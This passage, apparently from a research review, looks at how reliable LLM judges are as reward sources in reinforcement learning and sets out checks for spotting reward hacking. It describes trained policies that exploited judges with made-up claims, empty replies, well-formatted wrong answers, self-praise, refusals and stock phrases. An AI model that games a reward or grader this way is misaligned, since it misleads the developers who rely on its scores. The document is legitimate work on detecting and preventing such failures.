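The experiments use different substitutes for a correct checker. Liu and colleagues treated the gold judge's scores as the true reward by definition, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel, and Wang and colleagues used the rubric score without the bonus. Each substitute relies on language models, which can share errors with the judge used in training.

A check by an independent model is more informative when it disagrees with the training judge than when it agrees. If the judge reward rises while the independent model's score falls, something has probably gone wrong, as it did with Liu and colleagues' direct-scoring judges. If both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found a weakness that the two models share, and the gold judge's scores couldn't distinguish these cases.

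*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another model family over time. It treats only growth in this gap as a sign of reward hacking, so a constant difference in strictness doesn't matter. *Rubric Dropout* also notes that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". This comparison would not reveal the made-up policies if they deceived both judges equally.

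Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied training on factual questions with judges that had no reference answer. When several judges doubted the same correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse the question, even when a jury of judges supplied the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts in medicine and science. The panel members' F1 scores were 79.4 to 81.3, within the range of agreement between people. This is good evidence for the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but it doesn't settle whether a longer, more complete answer with more mistakes is better overall. Grading with physicians' rubrics and grading by the panel without rubrics seem to lead to different conclusions on that question. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, improved throughout the medical run with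 the strong judge, while the panel preferred the untrained model. HealthBench also puts 76.1% of its weight on what an answer should contain, so it may share some of the training rubrics' fault.

A developer can check the results of training without relying on a model's opinion by choosing a task with known answers and using those answers only in the final test. Gupta and Joshi describe a run of this kind in which the reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps. The policy's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In another run with such a reward, 43% of the policy's gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

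Wang and colleagues measured instruction following with IFBench, which tests requirements that a program can verify. The policy that had learned self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted preference. On Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The two benchmarks measure different abilities, but a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that was worse at following instructions.

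People can also read the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the made-up policies. Anyone can see that a refusal is a poor reply to a request for an essay on good habits, but finding a false claim in a long medical answer requires a doctor, and that doctor would need a lot of time to check enough answers to notice a gradual decline.

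## Can one tell in advance whether a judge is good enough to train on?

Reading enough answers to notice a gradual decline takes a lot of time, so developers would rather test the judge before training starts. They usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. This makes sense only if benchmark accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

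### Where accuracy predicted the result

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for judges that are given a reference answer. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer. The answers come from 22 models, and at least two people checked each answer.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a different judge in each run. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the benchmark and its J. The last column follows Gupta and Joshi, who read the results as a split between judges at or below 81% and judges at or above 92%. Yan and colleagues write more cautiously that weaker judges "may even degrade" the policy.

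| Judge | Benchmark accuracy | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

So a very poor score is a good reason to reject a judge. But with only four judges and one policy, the cutoff could be anywhere between 81% and 92%, and it might differ for another policy or set of problems.

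The result for Qwen3-1.7B is also hard to explain by how many errors it made. In the programming runs by Plesner and colleagues, random flips that reduced J to 0.6 lowered the policy's score by less than a point. If a judge with a J of 0.62 made the policy worse, either its errors were systematic or its J was much lower on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark.

Judges that score above 92% on VerifyBench can still fail in training. Qwen2.5-72B scored 92.4% and GPT-4o scored 93.2%, both slightly better than Qwen3-4B. Yet Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in the run that collapsed onto empty answers, and GPT-4o was the judge in the run where the model learned to write nicely formatted wrong answers. Those runs used different judge instructions and questions from VerifyBench, but a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have accepted both judges. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking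 among the problems their benchmark leaves open.

### One judge, several accuracies

A threshold like 92% also means little without the name of the benchmark. The small judge xVerify-0.5B-I scored 96.9% on its developers' own test set and 82.5% on VerifyBench.

Yan and colleagues made a harder set from 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these answers, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, although it would leave every group without an update. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the five judges, scored 72.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 65.4%, down from 94.0% on the ordinary set, partly because it was one of the five and the set contains only answers on which they disagreed.

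Even on the ordinary set, accuracy varies widely with the type of answer. GPT-4o was right on 98.2% of single-choice answers but 78.1% of equations. A developer who plans to train on algebra should use the figure for equations rather than the average. The test should also give the judge the same information it will have in training. Without the reference answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%.

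### A much better checker that gained 0.8 points

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models to decide whether an answer matches a reference. On a test set of answers from 15 models to four types of question, the xVerify models were right about 97% of the time, while Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based program, was right 65.9% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a source of reward.

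Much of the difference in accuracy comes from questions that Math-Verify isn't designed for. It was right on 29.7% of classification answers and 53.8% of multiple-choice answers. On mathematics it reached 86.7%, compared with about 96% for most xVerify models, so the overall figures greatly exaggerate the difference for training on mathematics problems.

The type of error matters too, because a policy can learn to avoid a rule-based program's wrongful rejections. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same work, report that policies learned to put their answers in a box so that Math-Verify would accept them. Some of Math-Verify's errors therefore disappeared during training, which left xVerify less room to improve on it.

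### When the less accurate judge trained the better policy

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 user instructions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every requirement. It scored each answer 25 times per requirement, and the researchers averaged the results. Where code could check a requirement exactly, a short program also scored the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the ranked pairs with Direct Preference Optimization.

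They compared the result with policies trained on pairs that other judges had ranked. The table shows scores on two tests of how well answers follow detailed instructions. One of them, IFEval, has a lenient and a strict check.

| Judge that ranked the pairs | IFEval, lenient | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
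| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one overall score | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

In July 2025, Skywork ranked fourth on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Gupta and Joshi note that the checklist judge was less accurate on this benchmark than specialised reward models, yet only the policy trained with the checklist judge improved on all five tests in the study.

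A judge's accuracy may still matter. RewardBench measures general preferences, while three of the five tests measure whether an answer meets stated requirements, which is what a checklist covers. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the Skywork policy won by a large margin. A benchmark closer to the developers' goal might have ranked the judges correctly. The policies also learned from a fixed batch of answers, so they couldn't find and exploit a judge's errors over many rounds, as they could with GRPO.

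In an early trial in the same study, the researchers discovered a fault in the checklists by training policies. Some policies wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

### The spread of rewards within a group

Accuracy on pairs measures only whether the judge puts the better answer first. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, derive a bound on how fast training raises an answer's probability. Apart from a term for the drift penalty, every term in it contains

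*r* − *V*,

where *r* is an answer's reward and *V* is the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. If all the rewards are close to *V*, these terms are close to zero.

Suppose judge A scores every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50. Judge B scores each answer 1 or 0 and is wrong at random 10% of the time, so right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. On a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones, A ranks every pair correctly and B gets 90%, counting ties as half. But in a training method that doesn't rescale rewards, B pushes the policy towards right answers 80 times as strongly as A at the same learning rate.

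GRPO's rescaling would enlarge A's tiny differences, but that helps only if the differences are real. If chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of A's scores, A ranks a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, and GRPO magnifies the errors along with the signal. Averaging 25 scores per answer, as the checklist study did, would raise this to 76%. A benchmark that averages scores this way can make a judge look much better than it will be in a training run with one call per answer. If A had to round its scores to one decimal place, every answer would get 0.5 and the policy would learn nothing.

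A developer can measure the spread of a judge's scores before training, without any correct labels, by having the judge score a few hundred groups of the policy's answers twice. The share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward shows how many prompts will produce no update. If the scores of different answers vary no more than repeated scores of the same answer, most of the updates will be noise. A judge that rewards only length can also produce a wide spread, so a wide spread alone doesn't show that a judge is good enough to train on.

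### What 300 wrong answers can rule out

A benchmark also can't reveal errors on kinds of answer that it doesn't contain. Suppose a developer collects 300 wrong answers from the policy, each to a different prompt, and the judge rejects all of them. If the false-positive rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

At *p* = 0.01, this is about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 1%.

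The prompts need to be different because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. If the 300 answers came in groups of eight per prompt, with the correlation of 0.53 that Xin found for rule-based checkers, they would be worth only about 64 independent answers, and the bound would be closer to 5%.

Even the 1% bound applies only to answers like those in the sample. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's wrong answers is a stock phrase that the judge always accepts. The sample has a 3% chance of containing it. But Huang and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 answers, and if half of those are wrong, the phrase has a 98% chance of appearing within ten batches. GRPO can then reinforce the phrase until the original test result no longer applies.

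The developer would need about 30,000 wrong answers, each with a trusted label, to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase in advance. Writing suspicious replies by hand takes much less work. The ten content-free replies that Zhao, Liu and colleagues used would have revealed the problem with Qwen2.5-72B in minutes, because the model accepted two thirds of them.

Testing a judge on planted replies can still give misleading results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the judge that later failed did not accept many more nearly empty answers than the judge that the policy didn't exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood attacks designed from its gradients, but a policy still exploited it during reinforcement learning.

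An audit before training can predict errors that stay the same during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of these false positives. But the policy never learned to exploit these errors, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps.

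### Measurements before a run

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every study of this kind should report, including the verifier's version and exact configuration, because small settings can matter a great deal. For example, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct, reworded answers. Researchers should also name the grader they use for the final test, since it may differ from the one used in training.

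The list includes the false-positive and false-negative rates, measured separately on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A single accuracy figure can't replace them. A judge that is 90% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers might accept 20% of the wrong answers and reject none of the right ones, or it might reject 20% of the right answers and accept none of the wrong ones. The first judge would do far more harm on prompts where nearly every answer is wrong. The list also includes attempts to fool the judge and the share of its replies that the program can't parse as a verdict.

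Swapping the order of the answers and rewording the judge's instructions are worth adding to the list when testing a judge. A developer can run both tests on thousands of the policy's answers, but they reveal only inconsistency, not a stable bias.

Google has published similar advice for companies that use judges to evaluate AI products. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts, using a separate judge for each criterion, and running at least two different models. For the comparison with experts, it recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. If 90% of the answers in a test are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, one such measure, is zero.

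This correction shows when a judge is lenient with ordinary answers, but it wouldn't have caught Qwen2.5-72B, which agreed well with people on such answers. Running two models is useful mainly when they disagree, because judges in a panel share many errors.

### Measurements during a run

A developer can't know beforehand which flaws in the judge the policy will discover, so the most important measurement is a trusted reward, recorded beside the judge reward throughout training for at least a sample of answers. For example, an expert could check 200 random answers every 50 steps. If the share that the judge wrongly accepts rises from 2% to 8%, the expert will find about 16 such answers instead of 4, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. This takes 2,000 expert verdicts over 500 steps, and those verdicts can also replace the judge's on some training steps.

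Measuring only at the start and end of training would reveal a failure too late to stop it. In the run by Huang and colleagues, the judge reward matched the trusted one for about 450 steps before the two diverged. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final version of the policy as well as the best one, because the best one may predate the failure. They also recommend testing the policy with several attempts per problem. In one study of models that learned from their own majority vote, accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for 0.7%.

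Even when the trusted reward improves, a control run with random rewards is needed to show how much the judge contributed. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse, so testing a second model family would also have raised doubts about whether the reward caused Qwen's gain. Such comparisons are still rare, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

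### Which checks have caught a failure

The table groups the checks by whether they have exposed a problem in actual training, have only found a judge's flaws on fixed answers, or have only been recommended.

| Check | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Trusted reward beside the judge reward | Exposed failures in several runs, including those by Huang and colleagues |
| Several seeds | Showed that five of ten otherwise identical runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* collapsed |
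| Random-reward control and several model families | Showed that large gains in some Qwen models did not depend on correct rewards |
| Planted empty replies | Confirmed the weakness behind one collapse afterwards, but did not clearly separate a judge that failed from one that didn't |
| Swapped answers | Exposed strong position bias on fixed pairs, with no training run to show the consequences |
| Reworded instructions | Exposed unstable verdicts on fixed answers, again with no training run |
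| Both error rates on the policy's outputs, at the start and end | Mostly advice, since Gupta and Joshi found almost no such measurements |
| Repeated scoring and chance-corrected agreement | Advice for evaluation, not tested as a way to choose a judge for training |

Most of the best-supported checks require a training run, so a developer choosing between two judges may learn more from a short training run with each than from another benchmark. A short run can still miss a late failure, such as the self-praise that became dominant only after more than 450 steps.

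Automatic monitoring, such as the auditing agent that Wang and colleagues built, could reduce human checking. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a language model looked for reward hacking in the work of coding agents. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, but it still made many mistakes.

Repeating a trial matters as much as extending it. If training a policy against a particular judge collapses in half of all runs, a single trial has a 50% chance of looking normal. The chance that every trial looks normal falls to 12.5% with three trials and about 3% with five.
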